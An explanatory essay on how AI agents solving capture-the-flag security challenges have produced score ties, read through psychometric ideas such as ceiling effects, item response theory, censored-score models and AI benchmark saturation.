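# Ceiling Effects, Construct Validity and What Capture-the-Flag Rankings Measure Once AI Competes

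## How capture-the-flag contests work as tests of skill

A capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a computer security contest. The organisers set puzzles, each of which hides a short string of text called the flag. Entrants earn points by submitting the flags they find, and a public scoreboard ranks the entrants. Players, employers and the selectors of national teams have long treated a high rank as evidence of human skill. That is now harder to do because AI systems solve most of the puzzles in many online events, and large groups of teams finish with equal scores. In 2026, fifty teams shared the top score at picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for students. When that many teams solve every puzzle, it is unclear what their order on the scoreboard shows about their skill.

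### Challenges, points and ties

*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes two main formats. In the Jeopardy format, the organisers set separate challenges, which teams can attempt in almost any order and without interfering with one another. Of the 879 events from 2015 to 2020 in the survey's data, more than 87% used this format and more than 73% took place online.

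The usual categories are binary exploitation, or "pwn" (getting the flag from a vulnerable program on a remote server, for instance by overflowing a buffer), reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography and forensics, where the flag may be in a corrupted file or a recording of network traffic. Marking is automatic and checks only whether the submitted string matches the flag. Almost no contests judge the method, although one in the survey, Qihoo 360's WCTF, added a jury that gave bonus points for good solutions. Elsewhere, a flag that took a person nine hours counts the same as one that an AI system returned in four minutes.

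In the attack/defence format, each team runs its own copy of the same vulnerable services. Michael Debono explains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), a post for the security firm OtterSec, that teams steal flags from one another's copies while repairing their own, and earn points at regular intervals for stolen flags and for keeping their services up. These contests are hard to host, and they made up about 5% of online events in the ENISA data, compared with nearly a quarter of in-person events. *CTF for education* (2026) uses a finer classification of four types, which separates attack-based from defence-based contests, but the dispute about AI is mostly about online Jeopardy contests.

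On a Jeopardy board the organisers may fix each challenge's points in advance, according to how hard they think it is. Or they may let the points fall as more teams solve it, so that the number of solves stands in for difficulty. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a page in the documentation of a common contest platform, gives a formula that amounts to this:

value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

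Here "decay" is the number of solves at which the challenge reaches its minimum value, and the platform rounds the result up. A challenge might start at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50. It is then worth 484 points after ten solves, 400 after twenty-five and 100 after fifty. Every reduction also applies to teams that solved the challenge earlier, so under dynamic scoring a team's points depend on what other teams do as well as on its own work. If one team solves the challenge by hand and forty others then get the flag from an AI system, the first team's 500 points fall to 232.

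Two teams that solve every challenge have the same total under either scheme, unless the event awards bonus points for solving something first. The platforms then break the tie by time. On CTFd, if two teams each have 100 points after solving the same challenge five minutes apart, the earlier team ranks higher. OtterSec's platform, rCTF, first compares the times of each team's last solve among challenges the organisers have marked for tie-breaking, then the times of their last solve overall. Tie-breaks can decide who wins prize money. At a 2025 event that Hack The Box, a training company, held with the research group Palisade, the leading AI teams finished with equal points. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) attributes its own agent's first place among them, and a $750 prize, to a final flag that came thirty minutes before the next team's.

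So contestants in a fifty-way tie are ranked roughly in the order they finished, but the rules can't show whether finishing early is a sign of skill.

### Teams and the global ranking

Most CTFs rank teams, which can vary widely in size and makeup. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that several major events set no limit on team size, partly because online organisers can hardly enforce one. At the May 2026 qualifier for the DEF CON final, about 73 people from a dozen Brazilian teams and several universities played as one team and came 28th of 686, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). Members of a Jeopardy team often split the categories between them and hardly work together. A team's place was therefore weak evidence of any one member's skill even before AI competed.

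CTFtime, a community website, lists events and combines their results into a yearly world ranking of teams. Each event carries a weight, which ran from 0 to 100 in the ENISA data and which reflects the quality of its tasks and organisation, the teams that took part, or a public vote. Under the rule that CTFtime has applied since 2017, only a team's ten best results in a year count. The rating points it publishes for individual events fit a short formula:

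rating points = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ place)

The second term matters a great deal when teams tie. Students at Rochester Institute of Technology held RITSEC CTF in April 2026, and the top two teams both scored 6,472 points, but the first received 97.28 rating points and the second 72.96 (CTFtime, 2026). Ties are not new, and CTFtime (2023) shows five teams level on 3,230 points at ångstromCTF in April 2023, with ratings from 172.6 down to 103.56. If fifty teams tied, the first would receive twice the event's weight and the fiftieth 1.02 times it. Finishing time alone would give the first team nearly twice as many points towards the world ranking, whether the two teams finished an hour or a minute apart.

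The CTFtime ranking also depends on which results organizers send to it. UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* (2026) announced two divisions in response to language models, "Regular" and "Old Fashioned", with the same challenges. Only the Regular results would go to CTFtime.

### Who relies on the rankings

Organisers use rankings from qualifiers to fill finals. DiceCTF's online qualifier of March 2026, to which CTFtime (2026) assigns a weight of 100, offered eight places to the best teams in an open division and four to the best teams made up entirely of players from the United States and Canada. Debono writes that players want places in on-site finals, with flights and a hotel, more than any other reward, and that the stakes are high for them because most are students.

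National selectors use CTFs as a first filter. *Meet the Season V, US Cyber Team* (US Cyber Games) reports that more than 1,300 people entered the open CTF for the fifth season of the US Cyber Games. Coaches then trained and observed 124 of them and picked 40 in September 2025. For the following season, *US Cyber Games Selects Nation's Cyber Athletes for Season VI Combine* (Gulick, 2026) describes eight weeks of weekly leaderboards, along with interviews and live attack/defence matches, and invites companies to sponsor the programme and scout the participants. More than 95% of those who reached that stage had competed in CTFs before. The leaderboard is one piece of evidence among several, but people eliminated in the open contest never reach the interviews.

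Employers also recruit on CTF results, and players use them to judge their own progress. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, argue that organisers seldom declare which purpose a contest serves, and each purpose has different requirements. A qualifier with eight places needs to separate the eighth team from the ninth. If fifty teams solve every challenge, speed decides who advances. An employer needs to assess one person, and a team's rank gives little information about any one member. A beginner halfway down the table may not care about a tie at the top, as long as improving still raises their rank.

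### The scoreboard as a test

Psychometrics, the theory of testing, has terms for these differences. An item is a separately marked question on a test. On a Jeopardy board, each challenge is an item, marked solved or unsolved. The construct is the attribute the test is meant to measure. For a CTF, that is some form of security skill, and much of the argument about AI is over whether that skill means what a person can do unaided or what a team can do with any tool it can get. An entrant's ability, written θ in formulas, is its actual level on the construct. Nobody observes θ directly, and the scoreboard shows only points.

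The oldest model of the relation between the two splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average an entrant would get over many imagined repeats of the test, with fresh challenges of the same kind and no learning in between. The error is whatever pushes a particular result above or below that average. In a CTF it might come from a challenge much like one a team member solved last month, a server outage, or the team's best cryptographer being asleep for half the event. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores, Var(T) ÷ Var(X). At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation in observed scores comes from error.

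The true score, T, includes everything that consistently raises an entrant's score, whether or not it reflects skill. A team that always spends more than its rivals on AI will do better at event after event, and that advantage is part of T rather than E. A scoreboard topped by such teams could be highly reliable, with the same names leading every weekend, and still be a poor guide to what their members can do on their own.

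That second property is validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores. Because validity depends on the interpretation, the same scoreboard may be good evidence that a team solves Jeopardy challenges quickly by whatever means, but poor evidence that its members could find the flaws without help.

Readings of a contest result also differ in what they compare an entrant with. A norm-referenced reading compares entrants with each other (this team came third of 663). A criterion-referenced reading compares an entrant with a fixed standard, such as having exploited a buffer overflow on a live server. Rank is norm-referenced by definition, and dynamic scoring makes points norm-referenced too. A fifty-way tie at the top weakens a norm-referenced reading far more than a criterion-referenced one, because all fifty entrants did solve every challenge.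 AI makes it uncertain whether a person or an AI system met the standard.

### How AI entered the contests

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, players used it as a faster way to look up code. Macaulay and colleagues recall that players pasted a challenge into a web page and, with luck, got back a script that produced the flag, though only for rudimentary challenges. According to *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player whose team had placed in the top ten at leading events, GPT-4 could solve a significant share of medium challenges from one prompt in 2023, but hard ones stayed mostly out of reach. *Skill or Shortcut*, from CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute behind picoCTF, dates the first shift in picoCTF's logs to the same year, when players began to solve time-consuming challenges more quickly.

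Language models solved cryptography problems first, because these come as readable text and code. Binary exploitation took longer. A compiled program can't usefully be read as language, and attacking one means running a debugger, reading the output and trying again, which early models could not do. Agents can, because an agent is a language model inside software that lets it run tools, see the results and revise its attempt.

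AI results in 2025 were uneven. In April, Anthropic entered its model Claude in PlaidCTF, one of the harder contests, and Claude solved nothing. The Hack The Box event with the tied AI teams was easier, and the winning agent there solved 19 of 20 challenges. By October, one team had reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at a single major European competition. An agent could do well for far less. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the strongest autonomous agent spent $95.32 and about four hours to score 4,900 points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard.

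Accounts differ on when the change became widespread. The essay dates it to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, after which players could easily write a program that fetched every challenge from the contest platform and started a separate agent on each. People then worked on whatever was left after the first hour. Macaulay and colleagues put the jump in January and February 2026, and think longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) contributed more than any single model. Their evidence is observation, their own play and three interviews, so the date is approximate. They also ran an experiment at a beginners' contest whose organisers had told them that language models were not much help and that no policy was needed. Their agent solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes.

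By 2026 the practice was normal among strong teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in that year's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another Hack The Box event, had an account designated for an AI agent.

### The claim that rank has lost its meaning

*The CTF scene is dead*, published on 1 May 2026, argues that AI agents have automated enough of the challenges in open online contests that "the scoreboard no longer means what it used to mean". Despite its title, the essay grants that AI cannot solve everything and that the hardest finals are still difficult for it. Security skill still affects rank, but the essay argues that how well a team directs its agents, whether it is willing to use the newest models and how much computation it can pay for now matter too, sometimes more. Hard finals don't solve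 the problem, in its view, because teams reach them through easier qualifiers that agents can clear. It concludes that recruiters learn less from a CTF record than they used to, and that beginners lose what it calls a ladder, the experience of placing higher as they improve, because automated teams take the places above them.

The evidence for all this is one experienced player's testimony that well-known teams have disappeared from the top of CTFtime, friends have lost interest, and a single prompt now solves some challenges. Debono, whose firm sponsors contests and builds software for them, agrees that the scoreboards increasingly measure spending on AI, and blames the Jeopardy format itself. Because a challenge is either solved or not, every team has the same maximum score, and Debono thinks that once AI comes close to it, the remaining differences are largely luck. Neither writer shows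 that the old ranking measured skill cleanly, and it never did, since it could set a lone student against a group of seventy. But the claim requires only that rank used to follow skill much more closely than it does now.

The claim combines two complaints. The first is that scores bunch at the maximum, so only time separates the best teams. The second is that the remaining differences come from something other than human skill. Either problem can occur without the other. Five teams tied at ångstromCTF in 2023, before AI agents could solve every challenge in a contest, and a contest with no ties could still rank entrants by how much they spent on AI. Harder challenges might spread the scores out again, but they wouldn't stop spending from affecting the rankings.

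## Ceiling effects: what a test loses when top scorers reach its maximum

A fifty-way tie like the one at picoCTF is a typical sign of a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test can't distinguish between people whose ability exceeds what its hardest items can measure. The definition doesn't require a particular share of perfect scores, because how much the effect matters depends on who takes the test and how the results will be used.

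A driving test only has to separate safe drivers from unsafe ones, so it can do its job even if most candidates pass and many do so without a single fault. The same test would be no help in choosing a racing team. *A Theory of Test Scores* (Lord, 1952) gives the general rule that if an institution treats everyone above a pass mark alike, all that matters is how well the test discriminates close to that mark. Whether there is a ceiling effect therefore depends on the test, who takes it and how the scores are used.

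### What is not a ceiling effect

Scores that pile up near the top of a scale have a negative skew, which is easy to mistake for a ceiling. Skewed scores can still rank people, as long as few reach the maximum. Lord points out that two tests of the same ability, given to the same people, can produce scores skewed in opposite directions. Someone who saw only one set of scores might think the group was mostly competent or mostly incompetent, when only the items had changed. Wright, in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, recalls the same puzzle from school, where a mark of 100% might mean the pupils were smart or the test was easy.

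Restriction of range occurs when the members of a group differ little in ability. If a final admits only the eight best teams, their abilities are probably close, so their scores will tend to be close on any test. Under a ceiling effect, the entrants do differ in ability, but the test is too easy to show it. The two often occur together, since a group picked for high ability also tends to score near the test's maximum. A harder test removes the ceiling but doesn't widen the range of ability, which requires a more varied group.

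A floor effect is the opposite of a ceiling effect. It occurs when the items are so hard that weak entrants all score at or near zero, so their scores don't distinguish between them. Claude's zero at PlaidCTF is an example, because a far weaker system would have scored the same.

Scores can also bunch at the top because the ability itself has a limit. Two people who play noughts and crosses perfectly will draw every game, and neither can improve. To tell this limit from a ceiling in the test, testers have to set harder tasks in the same skill and see whether the scores spread out.

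### How item response theory describes a test

The formula X = T + E says nothing about where on the scale a test is precise. Item response theory does, by modelling each item separately. In its two-parameter logistic model, an entrant of ability θ solves an item with probability

P(θ) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. An entrant whose θ equals b has an even chance of solving the item. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as θ passes b. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, an entrant at θ = 0.5 solves the item half the time, and one at θ = 2 solves it about 90% of the time.

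Lord's monograph used the cumulative normal curve for this relation. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, worked out the theory for the logistic curve, which is easier to handle and has almost the same shape. Birnbaum usually multiplies a by 1.7 to bring the two curves within 0.01 of each other, which changes only the units of a.

The model's assumptions fit CTFs unevenly. The first is that the weakest entrants have almost no chance of success, which suits a flag better than a multiple-choice question because flags are hard to guess. The second is that a single ability underlies all the items. Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, checked this for a 30-question physics test and found one dominant factor, about five times as large as the next. A board that mixes cryptography with binary exploitation may well fail such a check. The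 third is that, at a given ability, solving one item does not change the chance of solving another, which is false if two challenges share a trick. The model is therefore useful here for showing how a ceiling works, though it may not describe any real contest closely.

The central quantity is information, which measures how precisely a test locates ability at a given level. Birnbaum defines it by comparing how fast the expected score rises with ability and how much the score varies by chance. Information is the square of the first divided by the square of the second. For a single item, the slope of the expected score is aP(1 − P) and the variance of the score is P(1 − P), so

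item information = a²P(1 − P)

An item is most informative for an entrant who has an even chance of solving it, where it contributes a² ÷ 4. If the entrant would solve it 99 times in 100, it contributes only about a twenty-fifth of that. The information from separate items adds up to the information of the whole test. Lord (1984), in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Item Response Theory*, gives the corresponding standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate of θ:

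standard error = 1 ÷ √(test information)

A test with a ceiling has little information at high θ, because its strongest entrants have a near-certain chance of solving every item.

### A board of twenty challenges

Suppose a contest has twenty challenges, all with a = 1.5. Eight are easy (b = −1), eight are moderate (b = 0.5) and four are hard (b = 2). For an entrant at θ = 2, each easy challenge contributes 0.024 to the information, each moderate one 0.194 and each hard one 0.5625. The total is 8 × 0.024 + 8 × 0.194 + 4 × 0.5625, or about 4.00, and more than half of it comes from the four hard challenges. The standard error is therefore 0.50.

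At θ = 4 even the hard challenges have become easy, with a 95% chance of success on each. They contribute 0.102 apiece, the total falls to 0.51 and the standard error rises to 1.40. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Ability θ | Expected solves out of 20 | Information | Standard error | Chance of clearing the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.30 | 7.01 | 0.38 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 13.78 | 6.08 | 0.41 | under 0.001 |
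| 2 | 17.15 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 19.07 | 1.79 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 19.76 | 0.51 | 1.40 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 19.95 | 0.12 | 2.87 | 0.95 |

The chance of clearing the board is the product of the chances of solving each challenge. It is about 0.79 for an entrant at θ = 4 and 0.95 for one at θ = 5, so both clear the board about 74% of the time. They occasionally miss the same number of challenges too, which brings the tie rate to about 75%. The stronger entrant wins only about 20% of contests, and the weaker one wins about 4%. The same gap in ability is easy to detect lower on the scale, where an entrant at θ = 2 beats one at θ = 1 about 91% of the time and ties about 5% of the time.

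The discrimination of 1.5 is realistic for an ordinary test, since the median question in Wang and Bao's physics test has a discrimination of about 1.4 when converted to the same units. Abilities of 4 and 5 are rare, however. Testers usually set the scale so that a reference group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and if ability in that group is normally distributed, only about one person in 30,000 exceeds 4. In a student contest, such entrants would mainly come from outside the reference group, such as a professional team or a student with a strong AI agent.

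Lord noticed that steady scores can make a test look more precise than it is. The strongest examinees are practically sure of a perfect score, so their scores hardly vary from one sitting to the next, even though the test can't distinguish between them. On the twenty-challenge board, the standard deviation of an entrant's score due to chance is about 1.3 challenges at θ = 2, but only 0.23 at θ = 5. A team that gets full marks every weekend therefore looks precisely measured, although its scores provide very little information about how good it is.

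Lord also suggested converting information to the scale of a reliability coefficient by dividing it by itself plus one. If ability has a standard deviation of 1, the result is the reliability of a hypothetical test that gives that much information at every ability level. For the board, this value is 0.88 at θ = 0 and 0.80 at θ = 2, but only 0.34 at θ = 4.

### How much a perfect score can show

The usual estimate of an entrant's ability is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed results most probable. For an entrant who solves 17 of the 20 challenges, that probability rises with θ, peaks and then falls, because a very strong entrant would be unlikely to miss three. The probability of a perfect score has no peak, because it is the product of all the Ps, and each P keeps rising towards 1 as θ grows. On the example board, the probability of a perfect score is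 0.79 at θ = 4, 0.95 at θ = 5 and 0.99 at θ = 6. A higher θ always fits better, so no finite estimate exists. Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, gives "infinity" as the mathematical answer to what a perfect score is worth.

This also limits how far the standard error of 1.40 can be trusted. The formula is an approximation that becomes more accurate as a test gets longer, and 79% of entrants at θ = 4 on this board have no finite ability estimate, so the standard error cannot describe them. The figure is best read as a sign of how little information the board gives about ability at that level.

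A perfect score supports a lower bound on an entrant's ability. Birnbaum shows how to find it by locating the ability at which a score this high would occur only 5% of the time. For twenty out of twenty on the example board, that ability is about 2.2. The organisers can say with 95% confidence that such an entrant is above 2.2, but they can't set an upper limit. That may be enough for an employer who needs someone above 2, but it doesn't help an organiser rank the entrants who got perfect scores.

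Testers who must report a number for everyone can add an assumption about how ability is distributed in the group, called a prior. The estimate then balances the results against that distribution. If ability among entrants follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability after a perfect score on the board is about 2.5. If the field is stronger, with a mean of 2, the same score gives about 3.15. Lord (1984) raised this as a difficulty with the method, since an examinee's estimate depends partly on who else is in the group. All the tied entrants in one contest would still get the same number.

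*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* defends finite ability estimates for perfect scores on the ground that nobody would have set the test unless it suited the person taking it. A perfect score should therefore mean an ability only slightly above the test's range. This argument is sensible for a school test given to the right class, but much weaker when organisers write challenges for students and someone submits flags found by an AI agent, which the challenges were never meant to measure.

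### What happens to ranks, gains and correlations

At the ceiling, the order of entrants depends on chance slips and the tie-break. If 50 entrants all had an ability of 4, about 39 would solve every challenge on the example board and the other 11 would miss at least one. The scoreboard would place those 11 below the rest, although all 50 were equally able. The tie-break would then rank the 39 by finishing time.

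How well the final ranking reflects skill depends on what the tie-break measures. If finishing time were unrelated to ability, the entrant at θ = 5 would finish above the one at θ = 4 about 58% of the time, not much better than chance. If abler entrants also tend to be faster, the ranking is more accurate, but it is largely a ranking of speed. A few widely spaced people are easier to rank than many near-equals, so even a poor board often gets the order right when there are only two entrants at the top and they are far apart. Lord therefore distinguished a test's discriminating power from its effective discrimination in a particular group. Fifty strong teams with access to the same AI models are likely to be closer to a group of near-equals.

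A ceiling also hides improvement. An entrant who goes from θ = 1 to θ = 2 can expect to solve 3.4 more challenges on the example board, while one who goes from θ = 4 to θ = 5 can expect to solve only about 0.2 more. Both have improved by the same amount, but a coach comparing their scores before and after training would conclude that the beginner had learned a lot and the expert almost nothing.

*Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor data* (2025) measured this kind of error by simulating scores for the same people on two occasions, capping the scores at a ceiling and comparing the averages in the usual way. With 50 people, equally spread scores on both occasions and a true change of half a standard deviation, the usual analysis understated the change by 14% when a tenth of the scores were at the ceiling, 28% when a fifth were and 38% when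 three tenths were.

The errors were worse when scores on one occasion were 1.5 times as spread out as on the other. The usual analysis then underestimated the change by 44%, 61% and 72%. When there was no true change and a tenth of scores were at the ceiling, it produced a false difference of about 0.12 on the simulated scale, because the ceiling cut more off the wider distribution. This false difference was practically the same with 500 people as with 50.

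Ceiling effects can also create false findings when groups start at different levels. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* (2020) simulated well-being before and after joint surgery. Patients of every body mass benefited equally, but the scores of those who started near the top of the questionnaire could not rise enough to show it. Because starting well-being was related to body mass, standard methods gave biased answers about whether body mass affected the benefit. A comparison of how much weak and strong CTF players gain from a course or an AI assistant would be biased in the same way if the board were easy.

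Correlations usually shrink as well, because a test that gives people of different abilities the same score loses information that might predict their later performance. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* (2025) gave ninth-grade pupils the version of a reasoning test meant for high-ability pupils of their age. Each part still had some perfect scorers. They made up less than about 5% of the sample on any one part, but the authors warn that the resulting correlations with school achievement are too low. If an employer found that CTF scores no longer predicted performance at work, a ceiling could be part of the reason even if the skill still mattered.

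The shrinkage is harder to interpret in a group already selected for ability. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (2026) compared two intelligence tests in mathematically gifted children, who averaged 16.6 out of 19 on an arithmetic subtest. The paper suggests that ceilings may explain some of the missing correlations, and mentions a standard correction for restriction of range but does not apply it. That correction would account for the selection of the children, but it was not designed to recover differences among those who reached the maximum score.

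### Harder items and above-level testing

The direct remedy is to add items that are hard for the top entrants. Twenty more easy challenges (b = −1) would double the length of the example board but lower the standard error at θ = 4 only from 1.40 to 1.37. Adding four challenges at b = 4 instead would lower it to 0.60, and the chance that the entrants at θ = 4 and θ = 5 both clear the board would fall to about 2%.

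Lord considered the extreme case of a single scholarship for the best of 100 candidates. The best items for that purpose are those that the top two candidates would each answer correctly about half the time. It doesn't matter how many of the other 98 could answer them, even if none could. Most candidates would find such a test miserable, and it would provide little information about them. Similarly, each of the b = 4 challenges adds less than 0.006 to the information about an entrant at θ = 0.

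So a board of fixed length often has to sacrifice precision somewhere, and most testers have been content to do so at the extremes. Lord (1984) argued that, for most practical purposes, large differences at the extremes matter much less than smaller differences in the middle, and that testers who cared about the extremes would already be adding more very easy and very hard items. That may be right for a school exam, but contests that award prizes and places in finals are an exception, because nearly everything they decide concerns the top few entrants.

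Researchers studying gifted children had the same need. A test written for a child's own school year may have too few hard questions to separate a very able pupil from an exceptional one, so researchers used tests written for older pupils, a practice called above-level testing. Its best-known use is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, founded in 1971 and planned to run for 50 years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts. The researchers found four cohorts by giving seventh-grade pupils the SAT, an American college admissions test for high-school students, because it left enough "measurement headroom" to show the full range of aptitude among exceptional children. The fifth cohort came from leading graduate programmes in science and engineering.

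In the model's terms, the children's ability θ stayed the same and the items' difficulty b went up. The practice spread well beyond the original study, and talent searches now offer seventh-graders the SAT or the ACT. One research sample of ACT results covers more than 400,000 pupils over about two decades. *What Is Mathematical Giftedness?* describes a German programme for gifted pupils that does the same with a translation of the SAT's mathematics section, which has 60 questions to be answered in 60 minutes.

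Harder items can raise a test's ceiling, but they can also change what it measures. A twelve-year-old who takes a test written for students several years older may miss a question because nobody has taught them the topic yet. A test one level up may also still not be hard enough, as the ninth-graders with perfect scores show.

### Adaptive tests

Adaptive tests give strong and weak entrants different items to avoid measuring one group well at the expense of the other. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the person's ability and picks an item of similar difficulty, so the items get harder as the person succeeds and easier as they fail. The method follows from the information formula, because an item provides the most information about a person who has an even chance of solving it.

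Twenty items with a = 1.5, each matched exactly to the entrant's ability, would give information of 20 × 0.5625, or 11.25, and a standard error of 0.30. This would be true at θ = 4 as well as at θ = 0 if the item bank contained twenty suitable items at each level. Real adaptive tests do somewhat worse because the software has to choose the first items before it has estimated the entrant's ability.

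Adapting the choice of items to the test-taker helps only while the item bank has harder items left. One of the two tests in the study of mathematically gifted children was adaptive, the AID 3 (Adaptive Intelligence Diagnosticum), and the children ran into its ceiling about as much as they did with the conventional test.

An adaptive test also can't rank people by how many items they solve, because everyone solves roughly half. The difficulty of each item has to be known beforehand, and measuring it takes a lot of data. Wang and Bao used answers from 2,802 students to calibrate 30 questions. CTF organisers usually write new challenges for each event and keep them secret until it starts, so they have no comparable trial data. Reducing a challenge's points as more competitors solve it is a crude substitute, because it reflects difficulty only once the contest is under way.

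### Models for censored scores

When the test is over and nobody can add harder items, statisticians can still change how they analyse the results. The standard tool is the Tobit model. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (2019) gives its definition. Each person has an unobserved value z, drawn from a normal distribution, and the test has a maximum m. The recorded score y is

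y = z if z is below m, and y = m if z is m or higher

Scores recorded this way are censored, meaning that for people at the maximum, the analyst knows only that z was at least m. Dropping those people would be truncation, which also loses their number. The Tobit model keeps them and estimates the mean and spread of z that best fit both the scores below the maximum and the number of people at it.

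When its assumptions hold, the correction works well. In the 2025 simulation with 50 people and equal spreads, the maximum-likelihood version of the model came within about 3% of the true change, even with 30% of scores at the ceiling, while the usual analysis underestimated the change by 38%. In the joint surgery simulation, a basic Tobit model was still biased because the groups had started at different levels. A more elaborate version that follows each patient over time gave unbiased results, but it needed three measurements per patient. With only two, its estimates were close to the truth, but it overstated their certainty.

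The gain comes from an assumption about people the test did not measure. An analyst can check whether scores below the maximum look normally distributed, but the model assumes that the same curve continues above it, where there are no scores to check. If most of a contest's entrants work by hand and a separate group uses agents that solve nearly everything, the distribution of performance may have two peaks, and a curve fitted to the lower peak would provide little information about the upper one.

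Even a correct Tobit model estimates only averages, spreads and relationships for groups. It could help an organiser judge whether this year's field did better than last year's on a comparable board. But if fifty teams reach the maximum score, the model has the same information about each of them, and no later analysis of those scores can be used to determine which was best.

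## Benchmark saturation compared with a ceiling effect

AI developers run into the same problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks they use to compare their systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score close to the maximum. Saturation and a ceiling effect look the same on a leaderboard, but researchers measure saturation from the scores alone, whereas a ceiling effect concerns the ability behind them. The two approaches can give opposite impressions of how precisely a test has measured its best entrants.

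### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that researchers had no agreed definition of saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and approach the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. This definition does not depend on human performance. If several models all beat people but their scores differ clearly, the benchmark can still rank them.

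If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. The top systems score alike but well below the maximum, so a better system could still pull ahead. On LiveBench, for example, whose makers update its questions regularly, the top five models were within 1.09 percentage points of each other, at about 79%. The systems may share a weakness, the scores may be too noisy to show a real difference, or the benchmark itself may be faulty. For instance, some of the automatic tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, which holds scores down however good the model is.

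A CTF board could stagnate too. If it had many easy challenges, a few nearly impossible ones and nothing in between, most good teams would solve the same easy ones and tie below the maximum score. The remedy would be to add challenges of medium difficulty. At picoCTF in 2026, fifty teams reached the top score, so only harder challenges could have separated them.

### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth systems with the error expected in that gap. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the error in a score s on a benchmark of n questions is roughly

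standard error = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n^α)

With α = 1, this is the usual formula for a proportion. The authors set α = 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They call n^α the effective test size. The gap between the top score s₁ and the fifth score s₅, divided by its standard error, is

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ n^α)

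and the saturation index is

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth systems have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. The authors divide it into five levels: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

The choice of α can change the verdict even when the scores stay the same. If the best system scores 0.95 on a benchmark of 500 questions and the fifth scores 0.93, the two products under the root add up to 0.1126. With α = 0.5, the effective size is 22.4 and the standard error of the gap is 0.071. R is then 0.02 ÷ 0.071, or 0.28, and the index is 0.92, which is very high. With α = 1, the effective size is the full 500, the standard error falls to 0.015, R rises to 1.33 and the index drops to 0.17, which is low.

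The same thing happens with real benchmarks. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and Akhtar and colleagues report an index of 0.92. With α = 1, the same scores would give 0.14.

The authors chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With α = 1, the largest would have tiny errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. That is a reason of convenience for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes. It isn't evidence that 500 questions carry only as much information as 22. The authors also tested how much their settings mattered:

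| Settings compared | Rank correlation of the indices | Benchmarks that keep the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 systems instead of top 5 | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of α = 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of α = 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated barely depends on the settings, which the authors reasonably find reassuring. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep the same saturation level when α changes from 0.5 to 1. Most of the others move to a neighbouring level, although the 500-question example above drops three.

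A gap is statistically significant at the 95% level when R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. In the 500-question example, R is below 1.96 under either setting, so the gap between the first and fifth systems is not significant even when the index is "low". The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the maximum. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading system is always at the ceiling. LiveBench therefore gets an index of 0.99, higher than Math-500's, although its best models still missed about a fifth of the marks. Because the index measures only how close the leading systems are to each other, telling saturation from stagnation requires looking at the scores themselves.

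### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

The authors collected benchmarks from developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 and from widely cited papers. They kept those with clear scoring and up-to-date leaderboards, then added some of the scarcer types. All 60 are text-only, and none is a hacking test. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high. The abstract describes this as saturation in nearly half of the benchmarks. Given how the index works, a safer description is that the leaders were closely bunched in nearly half of them under one choice of α.

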